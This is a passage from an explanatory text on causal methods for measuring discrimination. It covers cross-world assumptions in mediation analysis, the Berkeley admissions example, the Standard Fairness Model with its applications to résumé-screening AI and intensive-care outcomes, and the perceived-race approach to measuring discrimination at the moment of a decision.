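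An experiment that assigned both group and grade would give the distribution of Y(1, w), and one that assigned only group would give the distribution of W(0). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the cross-world independence assumption lets an analyst combine the two distributions. Neither experiment shows how the two quantities are related within one person. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) recount that Robins and Greenland said learning this would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Here that would mean watching someone's career in one group, undoing all of it, and watching it again in the other. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that an experimenter also cannot force the independence to hold.

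Pearl considers the cross-world independence assumption acceptable. In a structural model whose unrecorded background factors are independent of one another, it follows from the graph if the attribute affects no confounder of mediator and outcome. Pearl therefore sees it as much like the no-common-cause assumptions that researchers routinely make. Robins prefers weaker models without cross-world assumptions, in which the natural effects cannot be computed without further assumptions.

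Andrews and Didelez use a medical example to show that the two kinds of model can differ. Suppose knee surgery affects quality of life partly through walking speed. A genetic marker slows walking, but only in people who still have their natural knee. It also worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life, but only in people who have had the operation. Among operated patients the marker doesn't affect walking speed, and among the others it affects quality of life only through walking speed, so it doesn't confound the two in either group. But it does link W(0) to Y(1, w), which biases the natural effects. The workplace equivalent would be a trait that affected promotion only in group 0 and pay at a given grade only in group 1. That pattern would be unusual, and an ordinary common cause such as ability is probably the bigger worry. But the independence of background factors is a strong assumption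 in discrimination data for another reason. Fawkes and colleagues argue that selection into a dataset tends to make these factors dependent, which undermines path-specific fairness methods that assume independence.

### Deriving the natural direct effect

Given these assumptions, the derivation resembles that of the adjustment formula. Split the average of Y(1, W(0)) by the value of Z and by the grade each person would have in group 0:

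E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y(1, w) | W(0) = w, Z = z] P(W(0) = w | Z = z) P(Z = z).

This is only probability. Cross-world independence now allows us to drop W(0) = w from the inner average:

E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y(1, w) | Z = z] P(W(0) = w | Z = z) P(Z = z).

No term mixes the two worlds any longer. Because group is as good as random given Z, we can compute the pay term among members of group 1 and the grade term among members of group 0. Because grade is as good as random within group 1 given Z, we can compute the pay term among those members who actually hold grade w. Consistency replaces potential outcomes with recorded ones:

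E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | A = 1, W = w, Z = z] P(W = w | A = 0, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The same steps give E[Y(0)], with A = 0 in the pay term. Subtracting,

NDE = Σ_z Σ_w {E[Y | A = 1, W = w, Z = z] − E[Y | A = 0, W = w, Z = z]} P(W = w | A = 0, Z = z) P(Z = z).

So the natural direct effect is the pay gap at each grade, averaged over the grades that group 0 holds.

Pearl's 2014 article applies the formula to an invented training programme whose students do more homework. With the programme, 80% of students who do a lot of homework pass the exam and 40% of the others do. Without it, 40% of students do a lot of homework, and the pass rates are 30% for them and 20% for the others. The natural direct effect is 0.4 × (80 − 30) + 0.6 × (40 − 20) = 32 percentage points.

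That answer depends on the cross-world assumption. Andrews and Didelez give bounds that drop this assumption but keep the others. For Pearl's figures, the bounds run from −4 to 56 points, so without the assumption the data would not settle whether the direct effect is positive. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes earlier bounds of this kind as valid but possibly wider than necessary.

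### Berkeley, and Kruskal's objection

In Berkeley's 1973 admissions, department is the mediator between gender and admission. The university-wide rates given earlier, 44% for men and 34% for women, cover 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports these counts but puts the women's rate at 35%. Textbooks usually print the figures for six departments with 4,526 applicants.

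| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Across these six departments, about 45% of men and 30% of women were admitted. Plečko and Bareinboim quote this gap of 14 points, which is larger than the gap for the whole university. Women mostly applied to departments C to F, which rejected most applicants of either sex. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* adjusts the rates so that men and women each have the same mix of departments as all applicants, and the rates become 39% for men and 43% for women.

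The natural direct effect uses one group's mix of departments, and the result depends on which group's mix is used. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at women's rates, about 52% of them would have got in instead of 45%, a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour. If women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at men's rates, 30% of them would have got in, the same share as were actually admitted, so the direct effect is about zero. The two results differ mostly because department A favoured women by 20 points but received eight times as many applications from men. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how men would have fared if departments had treated them as women, and the second measures how women would have fared if departments had treated them as men.

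In the original 1975 analysis, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found about as many departments favouring women as favouring men. After pooling the departments properly, they reported a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden common cause of department and admission could make this comparison misleading. If such a cause exists, department is a collider on the path gender → department ← hidden cause → admission, and comparing applicants within departments opens that path.

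A hypothetical university shows how badly this can go. It has two departments, and 1,200 men and 1,200 women apply. Half of each group is well prepared, but nobody records preparation. Each department admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of other men, but only 70% of well-prepared women and 30% of other women.

| Department | Men applying (well prepared) | Men admitted | Women applying (well prepared) | Women admitted |
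|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 960 (560) | 608, or 63% | 240 (200) | 152, or 63% |
| Y | 240 (40) | 112, or 47% | 960 (400) | 448, or 47% |

Overall, 60% of men and 50% of women get in. The two departments apply the same standards as each other, so the choice between them makes no difference, and the whole gap is direct discrimination. Yet men and women are admitted at identical rates within each department, because the women there are better prepared than the men. An analyst who adjusts for department would therefore wrongly attribute the whole gap to women's choice of department. Kruskal's objection doesn't establish that anything like this happened at Berkeley, and the invented example works only if preparation strongly influences where people apply. But the objection does mean that equal admission rates within departments don't rule out discrimination by a university.

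Recording preparation would solve the problem here, because gender does not affect it. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, gender would affect preparation, and condition 4 would fail.

### When the attribute affects the confounder

Return to the job grades, and suppose that group membership also affects ability, in the sense of developed skill, perhaps through worse schools:

U = −0.5A + v,

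where v has a variance of 1 and is independent of everything else. The equations for grade and pay stay as they were:

S = −A + U + e

Y = −A + S + 2U.

The effect that does not pass through grade now has two parts. The employer pays $1,000 less to members of group 1 at equal grade and ability. Members of group 1 also have half a unit less ability, which lowers their pay by another $1,000 at any given grade, so the total is −2 in thousands of dollars.

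Neither regression recovers this effect. With ability included, the coefficient on group is −1, because holding ability fixed removes the path group → ability → pay. With ability left out, the path grade ← ability → pay is open again. Substituting for ability, U, in the grade equation gives S = −1.5A + v + e, and the best prediction of v from group and grade is 0.5(S + 1.5A). The best prediction of ability is therefore −0.5A + 0.5(S + 1.5A) = 0.25A + 0.5S. Substituting this into the pay equation gives −0.5A + 2S, so the coefficient on group is −0.5. Estimating the effect of grade on pay requires adjusting for ability, but estimating the effect of group membership on pay requires not adjusting for it.

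Sequential g-estimation does the two jobs separately.

1. Regress pay on group, grade and ability. The coefficient on grade is 1, which is correct because ability blocks the backdoor path from grade.
2. Subtract grade's contribution from each person's pay: Y − S = −A + 2U.
3. Regress what remains on group alone. Since −A + 2U = −A + 2(−0.5A + v) = −2A + 2v, the coefficient is −2.

The method still requires that no unrecorded variable confounds group and pay, or grade and pay. Here it also assumes that a grade is worth the same to both groups. Imai and colleagues trace a general version of this no-interaction assumption to Robins, who used it to identify natural effects while adjusting for confounders that the treatment affects. They also quote critics who call it "very restrictive and unrealistic". An employer who discriminates may well violate it, for example by giving members of group 1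 smaller rises on promotion. In that case the analyst could still estimate a controlled direct effect at a chosen grade, but not the natural direct effect.

### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that some extra assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst wants the effect along certain paths only, including one that runs from the attribute through a variable R to the outcome, but excluding another path from R to the outcome. Then the graph and all possible experiments together do not determine the effect. If the variables share no unrecorded causes, this is the only pattern that prevents experiments from determining it.

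Ability is such a variable in the job example. Holding grade at its group-0 value while everything else changes requires ability to take its group-1 value where it affects pay directly and its group-0 value where it affects grade. Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because it "tries to have it both ways".

The proof constructs two models that predict the same result for every experiment but give different values for the effect. Let R be a qualification. Employers promote exactly those who have it. Everyone who is qualified or promoted earns high pay, and half of the rest also do, by luck. The population has three equal parts, which differ in whether a person would be qualified as a member of each group.

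| Part of the population | Model 1: in group 0 | Model 1: in group 1 | Model 2: in group 0 | Model 2: in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, two thirds of people would be qualified if they were in group 0, and one third would be if they were in group 1. Experiments can reveal those proportions but not which people would be qualified in each case. In both models, five sixths of people would earn high pay if they were in group 0.

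Suppose everyone had the qualification they would have in group 1 and the promotion they would have in group 0. In Model 1, each person would have one or the other, so everyone would earn high pay and the natural direct effect would be one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. In Model 2, the last third would have neither and their pay would depend on luck, so the share with high pay would stay at five sixths and the effect would be zero.

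Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, which is why g-estimation could recover −2. In a linear model, each group's average pay depends only on its average ability, regardless of which individuals have more of it.

### What interventional effects measure instead

Interventional effects avoid the two worlds by changing the question. In place of the grade a person would have had in group 0, each person receives a grade G drawn at random from the grades that group 0 would hold, among people with the same Z. The direct effect is then

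E[Y(1, G)] − E[Y(0, G)].

Because the draw is random, G is independent of Y(1, w). The analyst needs only the distribution of grades in group 0 and the average pay of each group at each fixed grade. The average pay can be estimated from the records if they include ability, even if group membership affects ability. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) develops an earlier, related idea, the standardised direct effect, and shows that the natural direct effect requires an additional condition.

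In the linear job example, the interventional direct effect is also −2. In the qualification example, it is necessarily the same in Model 1 and Model 2, a loss of about 6 points for group 1, whereas the natural direct effect was a gain of 17 points or zero, depending on the model. The interventional estimate is accurate, but it applies to a firm that promotes people at random. This changes the baseline too. Under random promotion, 94% of people in group 0 would earn high pay, compared with 83% when employers promote the qualified, because some people who lack the qualification are also promoted.

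The interventional indirect effect, which compares draws from the two groups' grades, can be nonzero even when nobody earns less because group membership lowered their grade. For example, group membership might lower the grades only of staff on fixed salaries, while pay depends on grade only for everyone else. If the draws ignore who is on a fixed salary, they still give lower grades to people whose pay depends on grade, so the indirect effect is not zero. The effect is therefore poor evidence about what happened to any particular employee, though it may still be useful for predicting what would happen if one group's grades came to resemble the other's.

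*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers an alternative theory of mediation that uses neither cross-world quantities nor interventions on the mediator, so future randomised trials could test its claims. It stays close to the theory of natural effects except where there is a recanting witness. Naimi and colleagues (2014) suggest that controlled direct effects may serve public health questions better than natural ones. For pay, a controlled direct effect is the gap that would remain if everyone held the same grade, and it requires no cross-world assumption even when group membership affects ability. But this effect may differ by grade, and it has no indirect counterpart because, as Pearl observes, fixing the mediator at any value cannot disable the direct path.

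## The view that disparities can be divided by causal path

The computer scientists Junzhe Zhang, Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim argue that analysts should divide a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and that one reusable causal model is enough to do this in a wide range of studies. Analysts cannot tell from the gap alone which mechanism produced it, yet courts treat these mechanisms differently.

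### Two models with the same gap

Plečko and Bareinboim make the first point with two invented models of university admissions. Let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and let W = 1 for applicants to science departments and 0 for applicants to arts and humanities. In both models, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science. The chance of admission is

Model 1: P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.7W

Model 2: P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.14A.

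In Model 1, the university ignores gender. Men are 20 percentage points more likely to apply to science, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to be admitted, so the gender gap in admission rates is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 points. In Model 2, the university ignores department and raises men's chance of admission by 14 points.

| Admission rate | Model 1, women | Model 1, men | Model 2, women | Model 2, men |
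|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Science | 80% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| All applicants | 45% | 59% | 10% | 24% |

In the story, rejected applicants sue, using the 14-point gap as evidence. Their data scientists present the court with Model 2, although Model 1 is true. More applicants would not help the court tell the models apart, because both give a 14-point gap however many people apply. (The overall rates differ between the models, but raising the 0.1 in Model 2 to 0.45 would make those rates identical.)

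A gap of zero is no more informative, since a direct effect against women could cancel an indirect effect in their favour. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore look for measures that must be zero whenever a particular mechanism is absent, so that a nonzero value shows that the mechanism exists. The raw gap does not meet this condition for any of the three mechanisms. A measure that does meet it can still be zero when the mechanism is present. For example, a university that favoured men in half its departments and women in the other half could have an average direct effect of zero and still discriminate in every department.

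The example is easier than many real cases because a table of admissions by department would distinguish the two models. The table would not be enough if department and admission shared an unrecorded cause, such as preparation.

### Why the parts matter in law

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice has unequal results. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious ones. An employer can defend a disparate impact by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a real need of the job. The university could try to defend its departments' different admission rates in Model 1, but would have nothing comparable to defend in Model 2.

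The spurious part is the newest addition. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires only applicants with a higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious applicants are hired less often, and one of them sues. An expert witness computes the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring and finds that all are zero, because education affects religion and not the reverse. The whole disparity runs along the backdoor path religion ← education → hiring, which those measures leave out. Whether such a disparity is unlawful depends on whether the job needs the education, but a court would at least want to know its source.

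### The Standard Fairness Model

The causal graph that Zhang and Bareinboim named the "standard fairness model" has four groups of variables: the sensitive attribute A, confounders Z that the attribute does not affect, mediators W that it may affect, and the outcome Y. In the version that Plečko and Bareinboim use, A and Z each have arrows to W and Y, and W has an arrow to Y. A two-headed arrow joins A and Z because they may share unrecorded causes. Either Z or W may be empty, as Z is in the admissions models.

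The assumptions are in the arrows that the graph omits:

- There is no arrow from A to Z, so the attribute affects none of the confounders. This is the no-descendant condition.
- There is no arrow from W to Z, and none from Y to anything else. A lender's decision, for example, must not change the income in its own records.
- No two-headed arrow joins A to W or Y. Among people with the same Z, group membership shares no unrecorded cause with income or approval.
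- No two-headed arrow joins W and Y. In the job-grade example, unrecorded ability broke this assumption.
- No two-headed arrow joins Z to W or Y.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If an unrecorded factor affects both age and approval, a backdoor path can stay open whether or not the analyst adjusts for age, as with birthplace earlier.

Zhang and Bareinboim observe that the model can fit any distribution of the recorded variables because it does not require any of them to be independent. It therefore suits many settings, but no amount of data on those variables could show it to be wrong.

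### The causal explanation formula

Let A = 1 now be the group that a lender approves more often. Zhang and Bareinboim derived what they call the causal explanation formula by inserting two averages between the ends of the raw gap, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]. Both concern members of group 0. E[Y(1) | A = 0] is their approval rate had they belonged to group 1, and E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] is their rate if the lender treated them as group 1 but their incomes stayed as they are. The three parts are

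spurious: E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]

indirect: E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]

direct: E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0].

The inserted averages cancel, so the parts add up to the raw gap. The published formula subtracts the indirect and spurious parts because it measures them in the opposite direction. The direct and indirect parts add up to the total effect for group 0, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0], even in nonlinear models. This differs from the direct and indirect effects defined at the start because the indirect part here begins with the lender already treating everyone as group 1, which is where the direct part ends.

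Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use versions that average over the whole population. The total and direct effects are then the ones defined at the start. Apart from the direction in which they measure the indirect effect, the other two are

indirect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(0))]

spurious, for each group a: E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)].

Here the raw gap is the total effect plus the difference between the two groups' spurious effects.

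The parts would add up to the gap whatever numbers stood in the middle, so the fact that they do is no evidence for the model. The assumptions are needed to compute those middle numbers. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives one formula that covers every average for a particular group:

E[Y(a, W(b)) | A = c] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | A = a, W = w, Z = z] P(W = w | A = b, Z = z) P(Z = z | A = c).

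The formula follows from the same steps as the natural direct effect, with Z weighted by its distribution in one group. The letters a, b and c denote the groups whose treatment, mediators and confounders are used, respectively, and the analyst changes them from group 1 to group 0 one at a time.

Suppose a lender's approval rate starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points for members of group 1, 20 points for applicants with high incomes and 30 points for older applicants. In group 1, 60% are older and 50% have high incomes. In group 0, 40% are older and 30% have high incomes. Income doesn't depend on age.

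| Average | Lender treats them as | Incomes of | Ages of | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y \| A = 1] | Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 53% |
| E[Y(1) \| A = 0] | Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | 47% |
| E[Y(1, W(0)) \| A = 0] | Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 43% |
| E[Y \| A = 0] | Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 38% |

The gap of 15 points consists of a spurious part of 6, an indirect part of 4 and a direct part of 5.

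If age is reclassified as a mediator, the 6 points move from the spurious part to the indirect part, but the direct part remains 5. With the group-specific formula, reclassifying a variable in this way never changes the direct part, because P(W = w | A = 0, Z = z) P(Z = z | A = 0) is the share of group 0 with those values of W and Z, regardless of which variables are labelled confounders or mediators. With the population version, the direct part can change, because Z is weighted by its distribution among everyone.

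The parts can also change if we change the letters in a different order or start from the other group, which is why Berkeley had two different direct effects.

### Sorting variables without drawing the whole graph

The Standard Fairness Model requires researchers to decide only which group each variable belongs to and whether unrecorded causes link the groups. They do not have to decide how every pair of variables is related, as they would for a full causal graph. Arrows within the confounder group or the mediator group do not affect the formula, because it uses all the confounders together and all the mediators together.

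Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with COMPAS, a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Non-white people were 9 percentage points more likely than white people to be classed as high-risk. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. The analyst does not have to choose among the 25 ways to draw arrows between the three mediators without creating a loop.

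A drawback is that the indirect effect comes as a single number. If a court accepted prior offences as a reason for a high score but not juvenile offences, the analyst would have to separate the two, and the arrows between them would matter again. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for such a separation. Its method removes chosen effects from text that a language model generates, such as invented profiles of job applicants, and lets the user keep some paths as business necessity. A user who keeps the paths through a variable must also keep those through any direct cause of it that the attribute affects. In the paper's example, the user can keep education's effect on salary but cannot keep only the effect of employment status. Education affects employment, so it would become a recanting witness, with one path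 to salary kept and another removed.

### An audit of AI résumé screening

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply the model to AI systems that score résumés. Earlier audits usually gave one résumé several different names. This reveals whether a screener reacts to names, but it breaks the usual relationship between sex or race and qualifications, so it cannot show how much of a gap passes through qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models scored them as text and four vision-language models scored them as images, each from 0 to 100. (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did both, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.)

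When the attribute is sex, race and age are the confounders, and when it is race, sex and age are. Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into job-related variables B, namely education and years of experience, and demographic proxies R, namely name and state of residence. They regard the path through B as defensible under business necessity and the path through R as redlining, the use of a stand-in for the attribute. Since B and R may affect each other, the result can depend on which the analyst changes first, so they average both orders. Let m(b, r) be the average score when the screener treats everyone as group 1, B takes the values it would have in group b and R those it would have in group r. Then

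job-related effect = ½{[m(1, 1) − m(0, 1)] + [m(1, 0) − m(0, 0)]}

proxy effect = ½{[m(1, 1) − m(1, 0)] + [m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)]}.

The two add up to m(1, 1) − m(0, 0), the whole indirect effect.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 cases, covering five occupations, three résumé formats, two attributes and four models per format. They counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and described five patterns, which can overlap.

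| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé has no photo and doesn't state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving almost no total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

In Mistral-7B's scores for construction labourers, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out. The direct effect was 2.4 points against men and the indirect effect was 2.7 points in their favour, so men scored only 0.2 points higher in total, with an interval that included zero. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. In Gemini's scores for accountants, for example, it rose from 0.1 to 1.9 points in men's favour.

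The 49 direct effects are hard to interpret. A screener that receives only a résumé can respond only to what is in it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer sex or race from clues such as names and education and then use the inference. But names and education are already among the mediators, so if the analysis captured them fully, the influence of those clues should be part of the indirect effect. Some of the direct effect may arise because the analysis simplifies the clues. To get stable estimates, it groups first names into categories such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and states into four regions, while the screener receives the actual name and state.

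Overlap is also a problem, because few men have female-typical names. For accountants whom Gemini scored from text, the direct effect was 5.3 points in men's favour, the proxy effect was 6.2 points against them and the job-related effect was 2.0 points in their favour, for a total of 1.1 points in their favour. Large opposing estimates like these can arise when a name nearly determines sex and the analysis has little data to separate the effects of the two, so the total effect is more trustworthy here than its parts.

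The assumption that no unrecorded variable affects both qualifications and score is more plausible for these résumés than for ordinary records, because simple rules turn the recorded variables into text. In using the population data, Yu and colleagues also assume that first names depend only on sex and age and surnames only on race, so Black and white women of the same age receive first names from the same pool. An audit of race using these résumés therefore cannot detect a reaction to distinctively Black first names. They also assume that years of experience follow a truncated normal distribution. The profiles come from people already working in each occupation, so a difference in education between male and female nurses may partly reflect who goes into nursing, but Yu and colleagues count the whole difference as an effect of sex when they estimate the job-related effect.

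Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model. They also acknowledge that the mediators could be divided differently. For instance, a school district might have good reason to prefer teachers who live in the state.

### Intensive care, where a direct effect had another explanation

The intensive care study by Plečko and colleagues covers 1,035,890 patients at 181 Australian hospitals from 2018 to 2024, 38,736 of them Indigenous, and 38,844 patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, 4,640 of them African-American. The confounders are age, sex and, in Australia, a socioeconomic index based on postcode. The mediators include diagnosis, severity of illness, whether the admission was planned and, in Boston, chronic illness.

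Treating socioeconomic status as a confounder assumes that being Indigenous does not affect it. Plečko and colleagues say only that being Indigenous may not "necessarily" affect it, which does little to justify such a strong assumption. If socioeconomic status is a mediator, some of the spurious part of the disparity belongs to the indirect part. The direct effect (better survival for minority patients than for others with the same recorded characteristics) would not change, because the study uses the group-specific formula.

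That direct effect depends on a different assumption, that patients with the same recorded severity are equally ill. Plečko and colleagues doubt this assumption, and in most of their further analysis they look for another explanation. They argue that missing socioeconomic data in Boston is an unlikely explanation, because poverty raises mortality, so adjusting for it would make the minority patients' advantage larger. Biology is also unlikely, because the advantage appeared in two populations with distant ancestry, and among medical patients but not surgical ones.

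They then compared admissions with census figures. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for elective surgery. The survival advantage tended to be larger in the groups with more excess admissions (a correlation of 0.45 across 12 combinations of age and admission type). This fits their suspicion about poor access to primary care, though the comparison did not account for how common each disease is in the two populations. If they are right, the apparent benefit reflects disadvantage. Plečko and colleagues therefore warn that the sign of an effect does not show whether a group suffers discrimination.

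Plečko later extended the analysis from whether patients die in hospital to when they die, using data on 249,958 Australian patients admitted between January 2023 and July 2024. The confounders are again age, sex and the postcode index. For each day t after admission, the outcome is the probability of surviving beyond t given A, W and Z, so the same formula divides the survival gap on each day. Many patients were still alive when their follow-up ended, so the method requires the length of follow-up to be unrelated to survival among patients with the same recorded characteristics. This is plausible here because the data extraction date determined how long patients were followed.

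The survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew for about three weeks and then narrowed, and after 80 days its confidence interval included zero. The gap was small because large effects opposed each other. By day 50, Indigenous patients' worse health on admission had lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points, in a population where fewer than 10% died, and this indirect effect kept growing. The direct and spurious effects favoured Indigenous patients. Someone who compared only survival rates at six months would have seen little to explain.

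This division depends on the absence of unrecorded common causes, and Plečko names two possible ones, genetic variation and living in a remote area. Remoteness could affect how ill patients are when they arrive and how well they do after discharge, which would bias the estimates of both the direct and indirect effects.

The analysis of readmission needed a further assumption, because patients who die cannot be readmitted and frailty makes both death and readmission more likely. Follow-up that ends in death is therefore not independent of readmission risk. Plečko repeated the analysis assuming a weak, a medium and a strong correlation between time to death and time to readmission. Indigenous patients had more readmissions through the indirect path, but the direct effect was too uncertain to interpret.

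### Does the template hide its assumptions or expose them?

Critics can object that a ready-made model makes strong assumptions too easy to adopt. An analyst who sorts the columns of a dataset into Z and W also assumes that there are no hidden common causes between five pairs of variable groups, perhaps without considering any of them. The output won't reveal a mistake, because the model fits all data and the parts always add up. Plečko and Bareinboim supply software for the calculation. Their definition gives zip code as an example of a confounder, although race may affect where people live. Berarducci and colleagues sorted the same census data in two ways and got very different effects. Selection into a dataset can also create the hidden dependence that the model excludes.

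Supporters reply that every interpretation of a gap needs such assumptions, and that a graph at least makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. Someone who attributes a 14-point gap to discrimination by a university assumes that nothing else explains it, usually without saying so. A stated assumption can also be relaxed. Zhang and Bareinboim already had an extended model that allows for unrecorded confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim call the standard model a possible limitation of their 2024 work and suggest partial identification, which gives a range of possible values for an effect when the assumptions are too weak to determine a single value. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops such an algorithm for the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

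The reply is right that the assumptions are visible, but this helps only if analysts examine them. In the intensive care study, for example, the researchers considered which way a missing variable would shift the result and used outside data to test another explanation for the direct effect. The résumé audit states its assumptions but reports its direct effects as discrimination without a similar check. Plečko writes that the no-confounding assumptions "should not be taken for granted" and need to be justified in each case. Plečko also lists, as future work, methods for measuring how much hidden confounding could change how a disparity is divided.

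## The view that discrimination should be measured at the moment of decision

Dividing a disparity by causal path treats race or sex as preceding almost everything in a person's file. Schooling, job history and criminal record are then possible effects of the attribute, so an analyst who wants the total effect cannot adjust for them. Some statisticians and legal scholars avoid this problem by choosing a later treatment, which is one decision-maker's perception of the attribute. Whatever was already fixed at the moment of perception is pre-treatment, so the no-descendant condition allows an analyst to adjust for it.

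### Perceived race as the treatment

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that studying perceived rather than actual traits addresses two old difficulties. An experimenter cannot assign a person's actual race but can change what a decision-maker believes about it, for instance by changing the name on an application. Perception also happens at a particular time, which separates the variables that came before the treatment from those that came after. Their examples are studies of race in trial courts' death penalty decisions.

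The legal scholar James Greiner (2006) had already explained in a blog post, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, that the idea works only for a specific person or institution, such as a sentencing jury or a firm that someone is suing. "The public" does not perceive a candidate's race at any one moment, so the approach cannot define the effect of race on election results. It also cannot define the effect of gender on salaries nationwide, because that effect involves every employer in the country.

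The choice of starting point is also partly a moral judgment. Greiner wrote in *Timing Is Everything* (2007) that the approach works well only if we are willing to exonerate the decision-maker for whatever happened before the first perception. If schools gave some applicants a worse education, a court does not normally blame the firm that later compares their qualifications, so a study of the firm's hiring can adjust for education. By contrast, a university that spends less on women's sport might point out that its female students are less interested in sport, but stereotypes probably shaped that interest, and we may want the university to counteract them. An analyst who agrees can't adjust for interest, which leaves fewer variables to make ignorability plausible.

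### The second-stage effect

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) develop this view most fully in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police officer's report on an arrested suspect and decides whether to bring charges. The officer's perception of the suspect's race may affect both the arrest and the wording of the report. The prosecutor's perception comes later and can affect neither. The arrest report is therefore a descendant of race as the officer perceived it, but not of race as the prosecutor perceives it.

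Let A be the prosecutor's perception, with values b for Black and w for white. Let M be 1 if the police arrested the person and 0 if they did not. Y(a, 1) is the charging decision that an arrested person would receive if the prosecutor perceived their race as a. The second-stage effect is

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1].

On this view, discrimination in charging is the average change in the charging rate, among people the police actually arrested, if the prosecutor saw "Black" instead of "white" and everything else in the file stayed the same. An experiment could measure it by randomly changing the stated race in files before prosecutors read them. Gaebler and colleagues say it corresponds to the legal concept of disparate treatment.

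Without an experiment, the analyst needs a version of ignorability that applies only to arrested people. Subset ignorability is the condition

Y(a, 1) ⊥ A | Z, M = 1, for a = b and a = w,

where Z contains the recorded facts of the case. Among arrested people with the same Z, those whom the prosecutor perceives as Black and those whom the prosecutor perceives as white must have the same potential charging decisions on average. Suppose prosecutors also read witness statements that the analyst never sees, and such statements are more often available when the suspect is white. Subset ignorability then fails.

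The no-descendant condition still applies under the new definition of the treatment. It excludes anything the prosecutor adds to the file after learning the suspect's race, such as a note on how credible the suspect seems.

### The identification theorem

Gaebler and colleagues prove that subset ignorability and overlap are enough to compute the second-stage effect from records of arrested people alone. The proof takes the same three steps as the adjustment formula, with every term restricted to arrested people (M = 1) and subset ignorability in place of ordinary ignorability. The second-stage effect is then

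Among cases with M = 1, the difference in mean Y between groups A = b and A = w at each value of Z, averaged over the distribution of Z in those cases, is Σ_z {E[Y | A = b, Z = z, M = 1] − E[Y | A = w, Z = z, M = 1]} P(Z = z | M = 1).

The formula has no term for people the police let go or for how the police chose whom to arrest. Researchers have long used it in benchmark analysis, which compares decision rates between groups after adjusting for relevant facts. The theorem gives the conditions under which the result has a causal meaning.

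Subset ignorability is strictly weaker than the sequential ignorability used in mediation analysis. With arrest as the mediator, sequential ignorability requires both race and arrest to be as good as random given Z, which would mean knowing what led the police to arrest some people and not others. Suppose the police arrest all Black suspects and half of white suspects, for reasons nobody recorded, and prosecutors then charge everyone who is arrested. Sequential ignorability fails because of the arrests, but subset ignorability holds because Y(b, 1) and Y(w, 1) are both 1 for everybody, and the formula correctly gives a second-stage effect of zero.

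Critics doubt that the weaker condition is any easier to satisfy when arrests are biased. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) object in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that it requires separate biases to cancel out.

### A simulation with and without the officer's report

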